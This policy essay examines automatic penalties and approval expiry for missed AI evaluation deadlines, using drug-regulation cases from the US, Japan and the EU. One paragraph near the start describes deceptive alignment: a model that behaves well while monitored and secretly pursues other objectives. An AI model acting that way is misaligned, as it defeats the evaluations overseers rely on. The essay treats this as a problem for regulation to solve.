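# Self-executing consequences for missed AI evaluation deadlines

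## Deferred evaluations and consequences that need no regulator's decision

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Not every test fits into the weeks before a launch, so a developer may release a model first and promise the remaining results later. A safety test due by a set date after the model's release is a *deferred evaluation*. Such promises raise an old problem in regulation. Once the product is on the market, the company has less reason to hurry, and the officials who could punish a delay have their own reasons not to. One answer is a *self-executing consequence*, a penalty or loss of permission that takes effect when a deadline is missed unless someone acts to stop it. Drug regulators have long dealt with promises of this kind, and lawmakers in environmental and technology policy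 have also written consequences that take effect on set dates.

### What a deferred evaluation promises

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much help a model could give someone who wanted to do serious harm. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy research institute, uses the example of a model that coaches a novice in making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give reasonably talented people with no relevant training some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make a specific weapon, and compare them with a control group that had search engines and textbooks but no model. Nobody can run this experiment, because success would mean a real weapon. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans, but these trials are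 still expensive and take a long time. Most evaluations in 2024 used a much quicker method, in which testers asked the model questions about chemistry and biology and compared its answers with human performance.

A quick test of that sort can rule out a dangerous capability more easily than it can confirm one. Answering exam questions is easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work, so a model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be much help in the laboratory. A model that does well may have memorised similar questions, or may know the theory but be unable to help with practical work, and a slower trial is needed to find out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI had described its deep research model, before safeguards were added, as close to giving novices meaningful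 help with known biological threats.

A behavioural evaluation measures what a model tends to do, rather than what it could do for a malicious user. One concern in some companies' policies is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' objectives while they monitor it but secretly pursues others. Good behaviour in a short test is weak evidence against this, because a deceptive model would behave well too.

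AI developers commonly test models after release. METR compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that nine set out when or how often to run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Developers can have fair reasons for putting some tests off. One of Anthropic's thresholds for weapons risk assumes an attacker with up to a year to invest, and a trial that copied this assumption would take a year, while competitors kept releasing models. Some evidence, such as how people misuse a model in practice, exists only after release. But a developer that controls the timetable can also postpone a test because it doesn't want to see the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

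A deferred evaluation is useful only if the promise specifies the test, the model version, the due date and who receives the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects a similar schedule for drug studies. Its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024 lists the dates a company should supply for submitting the final protocol, completing the study and submitting the final report. Until the company submits that final report, the public is exposed to the risk the study was meant to measure.

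### Approval first, studies later

The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* allows FDA to approve a drug on an early measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. FDA can then require a *confirmatory study* after the drug reaches the market, to check whether it works as the early evidence suggested. Since 2007 FDA has also been able to order safety studies of drugs already on sale. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes one such order. In 2021 FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a set of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts had argued against approval, partly because the safety data were thin. FDA required a further safety study of 300 patients, which had enrolled only 21 by the autumn of 2025. Liver damage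 was one of the side effects the study was supposed to examine, and FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases with a possible or probable link to the drug.

By FDA's count, 489 of the 1,636 open studies it had required (30 percent) were off schedule at the end of September 2024. The figure includes studies that missed any milestone in the original timetable, even an early one, so not all 489 had passed their final deadline.

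For an overdue safety study, the U.S. Code's section on penalties sets a fine of up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $1 million for all violations in one proceeding. If the violation continues after written notice, the fine is $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days, to a maximum of $1 million for any 30-day period and $10 million in all. The total reaches $10 million in about a year. The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, raised these amounts in its *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) to $377,701 per violation, $1,510,803 per proceeding and $15,108,023 for a continuing violation. These sums are still small compared with a large company's revenue.

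None of these consequences starts automatically. The company can plead good cause for the delay. FDA has to give notice, offer a hearing and issue an order, and it may reduce or cancel the fine. The company can then go to a court of appeals. In its *Notice to Industry*, FDA promises vigorous enforcement but says only that this "may include" warning letters and fines. Withdrawal isn't automatic either. If a company fails to pursue a confirmatory study with due diligence, FDA "may withdraw" the approval. Even the expedited withdrawal procedure involves an explanation, a meeting, a written appeal and public comment with published replies. It also involves an advisory committee if the company asks for one and none has yet advised on the matter.

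### One deadline written two ways

The *default outcome* of a deadline is what happens when it passes if nobody does anything. When an American drug study is overdue, the default outcome is that the drug stays on sale and the company owes nothing.

Suppose a law on AI gives a developer until 1 June to finish a deferred evaluation. The law could provide that "the agency may withdraw permission" if the study is late, or that "permission ends unless the agency certifies the study". If the study is unfinished on 2 June and the agency has done nothing, the developer can keep selling the model under the first wording but must stop under the second.

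The wording determines who gains from delay, even when the date and the facts are the same. A staff shortage at the agency or a long argument over procedure helps the developer if the agency must act to end the permission, and hurts it if the agency must act to continue it. Officials keep plenty of discretion under the "ends unless" wording, but they have to use it visibly, by signing something. A developer that had done everything right could also lose its permission under this wording because the agency was slow to read a finished study. A careful drafter would set the agency a deadline too, or make timely delivery enough to keep the permission in force while the agency reads.

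One bill in Congress contained both wordings. The *Accelerated Approval Integrity Act of 2022*, which Representative Frank Pallone introduced that March, would have allowed FDA to withdraw an approval if the company missed its enrolment targets or its completion date. Another clause provided that the approval "shall automatically expire" one year after the study's target date or five years after approval, whichever came first. A company that won approval in January 2023 and agreed to finish its study by January 2026 would have lost the approval in January 2027. If the target had been January 2028, the five-year limit would have left the company no extra year.

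An approval would not expire if a study had verified the predicted benefit or if the Secretary of Health and Human Services had found "adequate progress" on the required studies. The trade publication Citeline reported in *US FDA Accelerated Approvals Could Expire Under New Legislation* that the bill left companies a large opening to avoid the deadlines. That is presumably the adequate-progress clause, since one favourable finding would prevent expiry even if no study had been finished, and the bill put no limit on how long the finding would last. The bill did not become law, and ProPublica's page on the *Accelerated Approval Integrity Act of 2022* (2022) lists its last major action as 8 March, the day after its introduction. Current law has study milestones much like those in the bill, but it keeps the wording "may withdraw" and has no expiry clause.

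### Why a legislature would bind itself

An agency's power to withdraw permission may not be enough. People often don't believe a threat that would also hurt whoever carries it out, and with good reason. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in a 1977 paper, "Rules Rather Than Discretion". Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, explains that people and companies adjust to what a government announces, and their adjustments then weaken the government's reasons for going through with it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* for 2004, the year the two men won the economics prize, gives the example of a tax cut for investment. Once companies have invested because of the promised cut, the government can take it back and collect more revenue. Companies that see this coming may not invest.

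A threat against a late developer has the same structure. Before release, the agency benefits from announcing that it will suspend any model whose evaluation is overdue, because a developer that believes this will finish on time. By the deadline, many people use the model and businesses have built products on it. If, to use invented numbers, suspension would do users 100 units of harm and remove a risk equivalent to 30, an agency that cares only about the public will grant an extension, and a developer that foresees this will plan on getting one. This can happen even if the agency is neither weak nor captured, because Kydland and Prescott's result holds even when policymakers want exactly what citizens want.

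A legislature can avoid the trap by choosing the consequence early, before anyone depends on the model, but it must then decide with less information. According to the Nobel Prize account, binding rules reduce flexibility when something unexpected happens, and later research on monetary policy moved away from them towards having legislatures delegate decisions to independent central bankers with price-stability objectives fixed in advance. For AI, that history supports an independent evaluator with a narrow mandate at least as well as it supports an automatic rule. A legislature can also repeal its own statute, and the pressure to do so will be strongest when the model is most popular. A self-executing consequence therefore makes backing down harder but not impossible, and how much harder depends on the case.

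### Four designs and five questions

The history of drug regulation suggests four ways to attach a consequence to a deferred evaluation:

- *Automatic lapse*: permission to sell or deploy ends on a fixed date unless the developer has delivered the required evidence, so that waiting costs the developer its market.
- *Time-limited conditional release*: the regulator grants permission for a fixed term from the start, and the developer needs new evidence to renew it or convert it into full permission.
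- *Escrowed penalty*: the developer deposits money with a third party before release and forfeits it by missing the deadline, so that nobody has to pursue the developer for payment.
- *Public status registry*: a public list shows each promised study, its due date and whether it is done, pending or overdue, so that customers, investors and journalists can press the developer to finish.

Each has a weakness. Renewal can become routine, as it did for years in Europe with the muscular dystrophy drug Translarna. A deposit has to be large enough that losing it would matter to the company. A registry carries no legal penalty and is useful only if its information is current. The FDA keeps a public database of required drug studies, but most companies report once a year, so an entry can be well out of date.

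Whether a particular law would work depends on details that its label can hide. Five questions bring them out.

1. What triggers the consequence? A calendar date requires no judgement. "Due diligence", the standard in the drug statute, requires an official to make a finding, and the company can dispute it.
2. Who must act to stop it? It may be enough for the developer to deliver a study, or the agency may have to certify one, which puts a diligent developer at the mercy of a slow agency.
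3. How large is it? A company can treat a capped fine as a cost of doing business. Loss of permission hurts more as sales grow, but it also hurts more users, who will then ask for a reprieve.
4. Who can override it? An *override* is a decision by a regulator, government, legislature or court that stops or postpones the consequence. The adequate-progress finding in the 2022 bill would have been one, and it would have sat with the same department that was already free to do nothing.
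5. What counts as finishing the study? FDA separates studies whose final report has been "submitted" from those whose requirement is "fulfilled", which means that FDA has confirmed as much in writing. The 2022 bill was stricter, since a study that was punctual but found no benefit would not by itself have saved the approval.

It is harder to define when an evaluation is complete for AI than for drugs, because a drug's formula doesn't change. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, to the software around it or to how people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that a model that seems harmless under a half-hearted test may show a dangerous ability when testers prompt it better or give it more tools. A deadline for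 an AI evaluation therefore has to specify which version of the model the test must cover and how hard the testers must try.

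## Japan's expiring approvals for cell and gene therapies

Since 2014, Japan has allowed approvals that end on a fixed date unless the company submits further evidence, similar to what the failed American bill of 2022 proposed. The rule covers only "regenerative medical products", a category that includes gene therapies and treatments made from processed cells. By December 2026, eight products had entered the market this way, and three had reached the end of their terms. The health ministry refused one, the company gave up on another, and the third won full approval.

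### The legal tests and the clock

Article 23-26 of Japan's drug law sets out the *conditional and time-limited approval*. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024) reproduces its three tests. The product must be heterogeneous, as living cells are because they differ between donors. It must be "predicted to have the proposed indication or performance", which is a lower standard than proof that it works. Its expected harms must not be so large, compared with its benefits, that it would have no value. If a product passes, the minister may consult an advisory council and then approve it, with conditions, for at most seven years. According to *Conditional approval for regenerative medicine products*, by the lawyers 近藤, 淺井 and 古沢 (2026), legislators chose this route because variable cells and small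 patient groups make proof slow to collect.

During the term, the company reports on the product every year and in principle follows every patient who receives it. Before the term ends, the company must apply again, for ordinary approval, with evidence that the product works. If it does nothing, the approval expires. In the United States, by contrast, a drug stays on sale by default when a study is overdue.

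*Handling of the Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (MHLW, 2025) describes two provisions that soften the deadline. The ministry can extend a term by up to three years after consulting the council. The extension is added to the original term, so a seven-year approval could apparently last ten. Also, an application that arrives in time keeps the old approval valid past its expiry date until the ministry decides. If the ministry refuses the application, the approval ends with the notice of refusal.

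If a refusal comes before the expiry date, the approval still lasts until that date unless the ministry revokes it through a separate procedure. A company that submits bad results early can therefore, by default, keep selling until then.

### HeartSheet, 2015 to 2024

HeartSheet was a treatment for severe heart failure caused by poor blood supply to the heart. Surgeons took muscle from the patient's thigh, the manufacturer Terumo grew cells from it, and surgeons then opened the chest and laid five sheets of those cells on the heart.

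The ministry approved it in September 2015 based on a trial with seven patients and no control group. The trial had no primary measure of efficacy, according to Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*. Researchers later analysed the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Twenty-six weeks after surgery, it had stayed about the same in five patients and worsened in two. The ministry still considered that the treatment could be expected to work. It set a term of five years, and *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval* points out that the ministry's review report gave no reason for that length.

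Terumo had to follow every patient treated with HeartSheet and compare them with similar patients who had not received it. The main outcome was the time until a patient died of heart disease. The plan called for 60 treated patients and 120 for comparison. Terumo's statisticians had assumed that HeartSheet would raise two-year survival from 75 to 95 percent, a very large benefit, in which case 49 patients in each group would have been enough.

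Contracts with hospitals took longer than Terumo expected, and halfway through the term it had recruited fewer than ten patients, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. In January 2019, some twenty months before the deadline, the ministry extended the term to eight years, so the first product to enter the scheme had already needed an override. Terumo applied for full approval on 7 September 2023, when the eighth year was nearly over, and the pending application kept HeartSheet on the market for another ten months.

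MHLW's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) gives the results. Sixty patients in the main analysis had muscle removed, but only 49 received the sheets. Nine of the others had cultured cells that did not meet the product's specifications, one died before treatment and one withdrew. The 102 patients in the comparison group were on average ten years older, so the statisticians weighted the data to correct for age and eight other characteristics. After weighting, patients with HeartSheet died of heart disease at 1.9 times the rate of the comparison group. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 4.4, so chance could explain the difference, but there was no sign of the benefit Terumo had hoped for. At six months, ejection fraction had improved by 5 percent or more in 7.9 percent of treated patients and 16.5 percent of the comparison group.

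Terumo pointed to other measures. The share of patients with severe symptoms had fallen from 98 to 29 percent in six months among those who received its treatment, compared with a fall from 93 to 73 percent in the comparison group. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews applications for the ministry, was not persuaded, because the doctors grading those symptoms knew who had had the operation and the more objective measures did not support the improvement. PMDA also considered the safety unacceptable. It had found no new hazard, but chest surgery under general anaesthesia is hard on people with heart failure, and the studies had shown no benefit to justify it.

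On 19 July 2024 the ministry's expert committee concluded that HeartSheet should not be approved, and the full council agreed five days later. The only reason they gave was that the studies after 2015 had not demonstrated efficacy. They added that the original presumption of efficacy had been "not inappropriate". Hakariya and colleagues report that Terumo decided to stop sales the day after the committee met.

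### Collategene and Stemirac

AnGes's Collategene is a gene therapy for ulcers in patients with blocked arteries. It had stronger early evidence than HeartSheet, including a small randomised, double-blind trial in which the ulcers of all 11 treated patients improved, against two of five on placebo. The ministry approved it in March 2019 for five years. The follow-up after launch did not reproduce the trial results, and AnGes withdrew its application for full approval, according to a Japanese news report, *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* (春夏冬, 2026). The approval lapsed on 27 June 2024, the closest any product in the scheme has come to a purely automatic lapse. Its five years had run out three months earlier, so the pending application had presumably kept it in force until the withdrawal.

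Stemirac is the medical company Nipro's treatment for spinal cord injury. Doctors take bone marrow from the patient, Nipro multiplies the stem cells in it, and doctors return the cells to the patient through a drip. In the original trial, 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a standard scale of impairment. The trial took place at one hospital and had no control group, so it could not separate the effect of the cells from natural recovery and rehabilitation. The ministry approved Stemirac for seven years from 28 December 2018.

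The follow-up compared treated and untreated patients with neck-level injuries. The most severe category had 27 treated patients and 54 untreated ones, and the less severe group had 63 treated and 125 untreated. Nipro applied for full approval on 14 November 2025, six weeks before the deadline. The ministry's committee backed the application on 15 October 2026, and the trade publication Pharma Japan reported full approval on 17 November. It was the scheme's first conversion. When the committee backed the application, neither Nipro nor the ministry had published the follow-up results, so outsiders couldn't tell how strong the evidence was.

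### Approvals still running

Five other products are still within their first terms. The table draws on PMDA's *List of Approved Regenerative Medical Products* (2026) and on *再生医療等製品の市販後調査*, slides by PMDA department head 丸山 (2026). The slides misprint the approval year of the last two products, which puts their deadlines a year too early. The table gives the corrected dates.

| Product and company | Approved | Term | Extension | Position in December 2026 |
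|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet (Terumo) | September 2015 | 5 years | 3 years | Refused in July 2024, sales ended |
| Stemirac (Nipro) | December 2018 | 7 years | None | Full approval in November 2026 |
| Collategene (AnGes) | March 2019 | 5 years | None | Application withdrawn, approval lapsed in June 2024 |
| Delytact (Daiichi Sankyo) | June 2021 | 7 years | None so far | Term ends June 2028 |
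| Akuugo (SanBio) | July 2024 | 7 years | None so far | Term ends July 2031 |
| Elevidys (Chugai) | May 2025 | 3 years | None so far | Term ends May 2028 |
| RiHEART (Cuorips) | March 2026 | 7 years | None so far | Term ends March 2033 |
| Amchepry (Sumitomo Pharma) | March 2026 | 7 years | None so far | Term ends March 2033 |

Delytact, an engineered herpes virus for brain tumours, received its time-limited approval on the basis of a single-hospital trial of 19 patients without a control group. Daiichi Sankyo must now compare survival among all patients who receive the drug with survival among patients diagnosed at the same hospitals about two years earlier. Any other improvement in care over those years could be mistaken for an effect of the drug. The targets are 150 patients with newly diagnosed glioblastoma, 100 with recurrent glioblastoma and 60 to 100 with malignant glioma.

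Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, has the shortest term. Its follow-up compares the movement scores, after three years, of about 100 patients treated in an earlier trial with those of about 170 untreated patients. Chugai therefore doesn't have to find new patients, the task that delayed Terumo.

### What the expiry date achieved

Two products that failed to show a benefit have left the market without officials having to open a case against either. Terumo and AnGes had to apply to keep selling them because their approvals were expiring. Expiry alone has never removed a product, though. Officials rejected Terumo's HeartSheet, and AnGes withdrew its application. The deadline forced those decisions, whereas the American rules don't force a decision.

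HeartSheet stayed on sale for eight years and ten months after its approval, and Collategene for five years and three months. Europe's conditional drug authorisations, by contrast, run for one year at a time.

HeartSheet cost 14.76 million yen (about $99,000) per treatment, and national health insurance covered most of it. The 49 patients in the main comparison and seven others received the sheets, so the total at full price would have been around 830 million yen ($5.5 million). Patients paid part of the cost, and *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* describes this as patients subsidising the company's development work. Japan tightened its price rules for conditionally approved products in 2026. The physical burden on patients was greater than the financial one. Eleven of the 60 had muscle cut from their thighs but never received the treatment. Eleven of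 the 60 also died during the study, and in six of those cases a link with HeartSheet could not be excluded.

The follow-up was good enough to refuse HeartSheet, but it gave doctors only a rough idea of how the operation affects survival. If survival had risen from 75 to 95 percent, as Terumo assumed, the death rate among treated patients would have been about 0.18 times that of the comparison group. That is well outside the confidence interval of 0.8 to 4.4, but the interval still allows for a death rate a fifth lower or four times as high. The direction of the result also depends on the statistical adjustment. Before weighting, 20 percent of treated patients died, against 28 percent of the comparison group; after weighting, the figures were 26 and 22 percent. A randomised trial would have needed much less adjustment, but the ministry had accepted a non-randomised design in 2015, and an expiry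 date could not fix that later.

A company may also leave without properly showing its results. MHLW closed part of this gap in 2025 by promising that once a company has reapplied, PMDA will finish and publish its review even if the company then withdraws. This doesn't cover a company that lets the term run out without reapplying.

Hakariya and colleagues accept that the refusal of HeartSheet was scientifically fair and that the scheme worked at that stage, but they object to how officials first approved the product. Japan set up the scheme as part of an economic growth policy, hoping to lead the world in regenerative medicine, and they argue that patients and the health budget carry the risk when officials approve treatments on such thin evidence. They want companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval. An expiry date could make the problem worse if officials approve doubtful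 products more readily because the approval will end anyway.

The ministry had already answered part of this criticism in its guidance of March 2024. The guidance says that developers should not treat conditional approval as "a final goal" and that selling a product under it is one stage of clinical development. Developers must present a feasible follow-up plan when they first apply. The ministry also advises them to set a statistical criterion for success before the early trial and to consider randomisation and blinding in the follow-up design. Terumo would have had difficulty meeting this advice with its original application, because researchers chose the measure of success after the trial and the recruitment plan failed. But the guidance is not binding. It still allows officials to consider a retrospective analysis of a small trial when the disease is rare and severe, and it requires only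 a plan for the follow-up trial, while the critics want that trial to be already under way.

The ministry and its critics also disagree about the 2015 approval of HeartSheet. The ministry stands by its original presumption that the treatment would work. The ejection-fraction figures favor the critics, since none of the seven patients improved on that measure.

RiHEART will test whether anything has changed. It is a sheet of heart muscle cells, grown from reprogrammed donor cells, for the same kind of heart failure as HeartSheet. Eight patients received it in a trial completed in 2023. Hakariya and colleagues wrote that its maker, Cuorips, might repeat the HeartSheet story, and the ministry approved the product 14 months after their article appeared.

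### Small products and a widely used model

Several of the companies in the table are large, but the products that have reached the end of their terms were small, which gave their makers little reason to fight hard against expiry. HeartSheet reached 56 patients in eight years. Stemirac brought in 44 million yen in its first few months on sale, according to Pharma Japan's *Stemirac's 44 Million Yen Sales Within Expectations, Says Nipro President* (2019). That is about three doses at its listed price. Shortly before the committee met in 2026, Nipro told investors to expect only a slight effect on its earnings.

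The patients had little reason to fight it either. Someone who already had HeartSheet on their heart lost nothing when Terumo stopped selling it. If permission for a popular AI model lapsed, everyone using it would lose it on the same day, and many would ask the government for an extension. Japan's record shows that officials will let a marginal product leave the market, but not what they would do with one that millions of people use every day. Japan also hasn't tried the rule on a larger scale, since the expiry date applies only within a category that held about two dozen products in early 2026. Its conditional approvals for ordinary medicines and medical devices have no time limit, as 近藤 and colleagues explain, and an amendment that widened the route for medicines from May 2026 did not add one.

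An AI developer would have a weaker case for extra time in one respect. Terumo got three more years because suitable patients were scarce and hospitals were slow. A developer can run many evaluations on its own computers, and it doesn't need people with a rare disease for trials with human volunteers, so a term of months would often be reasonable.

The rule on pending applications would work badly for AI. It protects a diligent company from a slow agency, but it kept HeartSheet on sale for ten months past its term, and Stemirac for nearly eleven. Ten months could be most of a model's commercial life. A developer could file a mediocre report on the last day and keep selling the model until its successor was ready. An AI law that copied this rule would need to limit how long a pending application can extend the permission.

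Japan has also used a stricter condition. When the ministry approved Akuugo, a cell therapy for brain injury, in July 2024, it barred SanBio from shipping any until the company had shown that its commercial product matched the one used in the trial. The bar lasted until December 2025, and SanBio launched the product in May 2026, almost two years into its seven-year approval. Every month of delay cost SanBio sales from the start, and no patients yet depended on the product. The equivalent for AI would be to withhold release until the evaluation is done, which would mean the evaluation was no longer deferred.

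## Europe's one-year drug authorisations and the Translarna case

In the European Union, a *conditional marketing authorisation* lasts one year, compared with seven in Japan, and the company has to apply for renewal every year until it has finished the studies it promised. Yet the muscular dystrophy drug Translarna stayed on sale under one of these authorisations for more than ten years. Two confirmatory trials failed in that time, and it stayed on the market for eighteen months after the EU's scientific committee first recommended against renewal.

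### Who has to act when the year ends

The European Commission, the EU's executive, grants conditional authorisations on the advice of an expert committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) sets four tests. On the evidence so far, the drug's benefits must outweigh its risks. The company must be likely to produce full clinical data later. The drug must meet a medical need that existing treatments don't. The value of having it on the market immediately must exceed the risk of acting without the missing data.

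Each authorisation carries "specific obligations", which are studies the company must complete by stated dates. EMA publishes the obligations and their deadlines, and the company must tell patients in the package leaflet that the authorisation is conditional. Once the company has met its obligations, it can receive an ordinary authorisation.

A company that wants to renew its authorisation for another year must apply at least six months before it expires and enclose an interim report on its studies. The committee then has 90 days to give an opinion. If an authorisation started on 1 January, the company would have to apply by the end of June and the committee would give its opinion by the end of September, leaving the Commission three months to decide.

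The Commission may take longer than that. In that case, as in Japan, the authorisation of a company that applied on time "shall remain valid until a decision is adopted by the Commission". According to the regulation's preamble, medicines should not leave the market "except for reasons related to public health". The article on renewal limits the committee's time but not the Commission's.

The authorisation therefore expires automatically only if the company fails to file its application on time. Otherwise the drug stays on sale by default, as in the United States. The European rule does force officials to review every conditional drug once a year and publish the committee's opinion, but the company faces no consequences until someone signs a refusal.

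In the annual review, the committee mainly asks whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. It takes the company's obligations and their dates into account, and it can recommend new dates. Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues explain in *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs* that the Commission may vary, suspend or revoke the authorisation of a company that doesn't comply, but doesn't have to.

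### Two failed trials

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a rare genetic disease that mainly affects boys, whose muscles waste away because they lack a protein called dystrophin. According to PTC Therapeutics (2025), the American company that developed Translarna, patients can lose the ability to walk as early as age ten and tend to die in their mid-twenties. Translarna is for patients with a "nonsense" mutation, which makes cells stop building dystrophin too early. The drug is meant to help cells read past the error.

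The Commission authorised Translarna on 31 July 2014. EMA was unsure that the drug worked but recommended it because these patients had so few treatments, and PTC had to run new studies to confirm the benefit. The first, study 020, failed to confirm it. Its data suggested that boys whose walking was already declining might respond better, so in 2016 EMA's committee asked PTC for another trial focused on them. The request was scientifically reasonable, because a promising subgroup result in a failed trial may be due to chance and only a new trial can settle the question. But it also meant that the authorisation continued after the first negative result, and the committee did not vote against the drug until seven years later.

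EMA's *Translarna* describes the second trial, study 041. In this double-blind trial, researchers randomly assigned 360 patients to Translarna or a placebo for 72 weeks and measured how far each could walk in six minutes. Among the 185 patients in the declining group, those on Translarna lost about 82 metres and those on placebo about 90. The 8-metre difference could easily be chance (p = 0.36). After correcting a misprinted sign in EMA's summary, the confidence interval runs from 10 metres worse than placebo to 26 metres better. A standard score of motor function showed no significant difference either.

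The trial did not show that Translarna worked, but it did not rule out a small benefit. In 2014 officials had decided in the drug's favour despite that kind of uncertainty, but after two trials the committee decided against it.

### Eighteen and a half months

The committee first recommended against renewal on 14 September 2023. If the yearly terms ran from July 2014, the latest one had ended about six weeks earlier, and only the pending application kept the drug on sale. PTC asked for a re-examination on 4 October. The committee confirmed its opinion on 25 January 2024 and sent it to the Commission.

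Four months later the Commission declined to adopt the committee's opinion. PTC Therapeutics (2024) announced this on 20 May, and on 24 May the Commission formally asked the committee to reconsider whether the data were comprehensive enough to judge the drug, and whether additional real-world evidence changed the conclusion. If the committee had called the data incomplete, that would presumably have allowed another conditional year and another study. A March judgment of the EU's Court of Justice had led EMA to convene a new group of neurology advisers, so the assessment went back to that stage of the procedure.

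According to EMA, the additional evidence included three publications. One pooled the results of three trials that the committee had already assessed. Another measured how much 12 clinicians agreed about using the drug, and the third described a new registry for rare neuromuscular diseases. Only the pooled analysis covered effectiveness data, and the committee found several flaws in its methods. On 27 June, the committee recommended against renewal for the third time.

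PTC asked for another re-examination on 11 July, and the committee issued its fourth negative opinion in October. The Commission refused the renewal on 28 March 2025, which EMA's *Translarna* product page lists as the expiry date. This was eighteen and a half months after the first negative opinion, and for about nine of those months the committee had finished its work and the file was with the Commission.

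The delay was worth a great deal to PTC. The Pharma Letter's *EC calls for CHMP to re-evaluate Translarna opinion* (2024) reports that PTC's shares rose more than 21 percent on the day it announced the Commission's decision. Translarna brought in $339.9 million worldwide in 2024, only part of it from Europe, according to Fidelity's *European Commission Declines To Renew Marketing Authorization Of Translarna Duchenne Muscular Disorder*. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* reports that treatment cost more than €200,000 a year, so treating one patient throughout the eighteen and a half months cost a health system more than €300,000.

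### The case for keeping the drug

Parents, patient organisations and doctors wrote to EMA about Translarna throughout the review. Parents also spoke to the committee several times, and the new advisory group included people with experience of the disease. They had a serious case for keeping the drug. In June 2024 Translarna was the only authorised treatment for a disease that kills young men, and a boy who loses the ability to walk doesn't get it back. If the drug had even a small effect, taking it away would do permanent harm.

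PTC's best evidence of such an effect came from comparing two registries. Patients in one took Translarna for an average of five and a half years between 2015 and 2022. The other covered patients who had not taken the drug, whom doctors followed between 2006 and 2016. The comparison suggested that some treated patients kept walking for longer. But the two groups came from different periods and differed in other ways, and the committee considered the comparison too biased to outweigh two placebo-controlled trials. Further studies found that the drug had very little effect on dystrophin production, which made a large undetected benefit less likely.

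The Commission's stated reasons for hesitating were about evidence, and it eventually refused the renewal, so I don't think it simply gave in to a campaign. But the campaign was hard to separate from the extra evidence, because patients and doctors supplied some of that evidence. The procedure also gave the drug's supporters a strong reason to keep submitting more, since each new round kept the drug on the market whatever the committee eventually concluded.

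The refusal did not end all use of Translarna. PTC said the Commission had pointed to two articles of the EU's medicines directive under which individual countries could let patients keep taking the drug. The company's chief executive took this as a sign of the drug's safety and benefit, although the Commission had just adopted an opinion that its effectiveness was unconfirmed. PTC said it would work "country-by-country" to supply the drug commercially where it could.

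According to Institut de Myologie's *DMD*, French ministers ended one of these national exceptions, the special reimbursement, on 17 June 2025, less than three months after the EU decision. Britain had left the EU and could make its own decision. Duchenne UK's *European Commission rejects European Medicines Agency’s recommendation not to renew Translarna* (2024) mentions a separate British review, and after the EU refusal Duchenne UK reported that the drug remained approved for National Health Service use.

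### Blenrep took five months

On 15 September 2023, the day after its first vote against Translarna, the committee recommended against renewing Blenrep, GSK's drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The Commission had authorised it in August 2020 for patients who had received at least four other treatments. A confirmatory trial, DREAMM-3, then failed to show that Blenrep was better than a treatment already on the market.

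| Step | Blenrep | Translarna |
|---|---|---|
| First negative opinion | 15 September 2023 | 14 September 2023 |
| Company requests re-examination | 21 September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Second negative opinion | 14 December 2023 | 25 January 2024 |
| Commission's first response | Refuses renewal, 23 February 2024 | Asks the committee to look again, 24 May 2024 |
| Further negative opinions | None | 27 June 2024 and October 2024 |
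| Authorisation ends | 23 February 2024 | 28 March 2025 |
| Time from first negative opinion | About 5 months | About 18.5 months |

The dates for Blenrep come from EMA's *Blenrep* and its announcement of the final opinion. Both companies used their right to a re-examination, so most of the difference arose after the second opinion. BioSpace's *EMA Committee Votes Against Renewing Marketing Authorization for GSK’s Blenrep* reports that GSK then said it respected the committee's recommendation.

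GSK is a far larger company than PTC, so it had less at stake in one product. Myeloma patients had other drugs, including several that the Commission had authorised conditionally since 2020, while boys with Duchenne had no authorised alternative. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but I suspect the lack of an alternative mattered more than the company's size, because it gave the Commission a public-health reason to hesitate.

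Even five months understates how long the European process took. According to The Pharma Letter's *Multiple myeloma drug Blenrep authorization should not be renewed, says EMA* (2023), GSK had started to withdraw Blenrep in the United States in November 2022, after the same trial failed and the FDA asked it to. The European authorisation lasted another fifteen months. The FDA's request was enough without an expiry date because GSK agreed to it. The default outcome matters most when a company wants to contest withdrawal, and in those cases the European rule is weaker than its one-year term suggests.

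### How conditional authorisations usually end

Refusals like these are rare. Manellari and colleagues traced 71 conditional authorisations, excluding vaccines, from 2006 to November 2022. None ended because the Commission refused a renewal. By the end of that period, 33 had become ordinary authorisations, 35 were still conditional and three had ended. Two of the three ended for commercial reasons, and the third, for the cancer drug Lartruvo, ended because the drug did not work.

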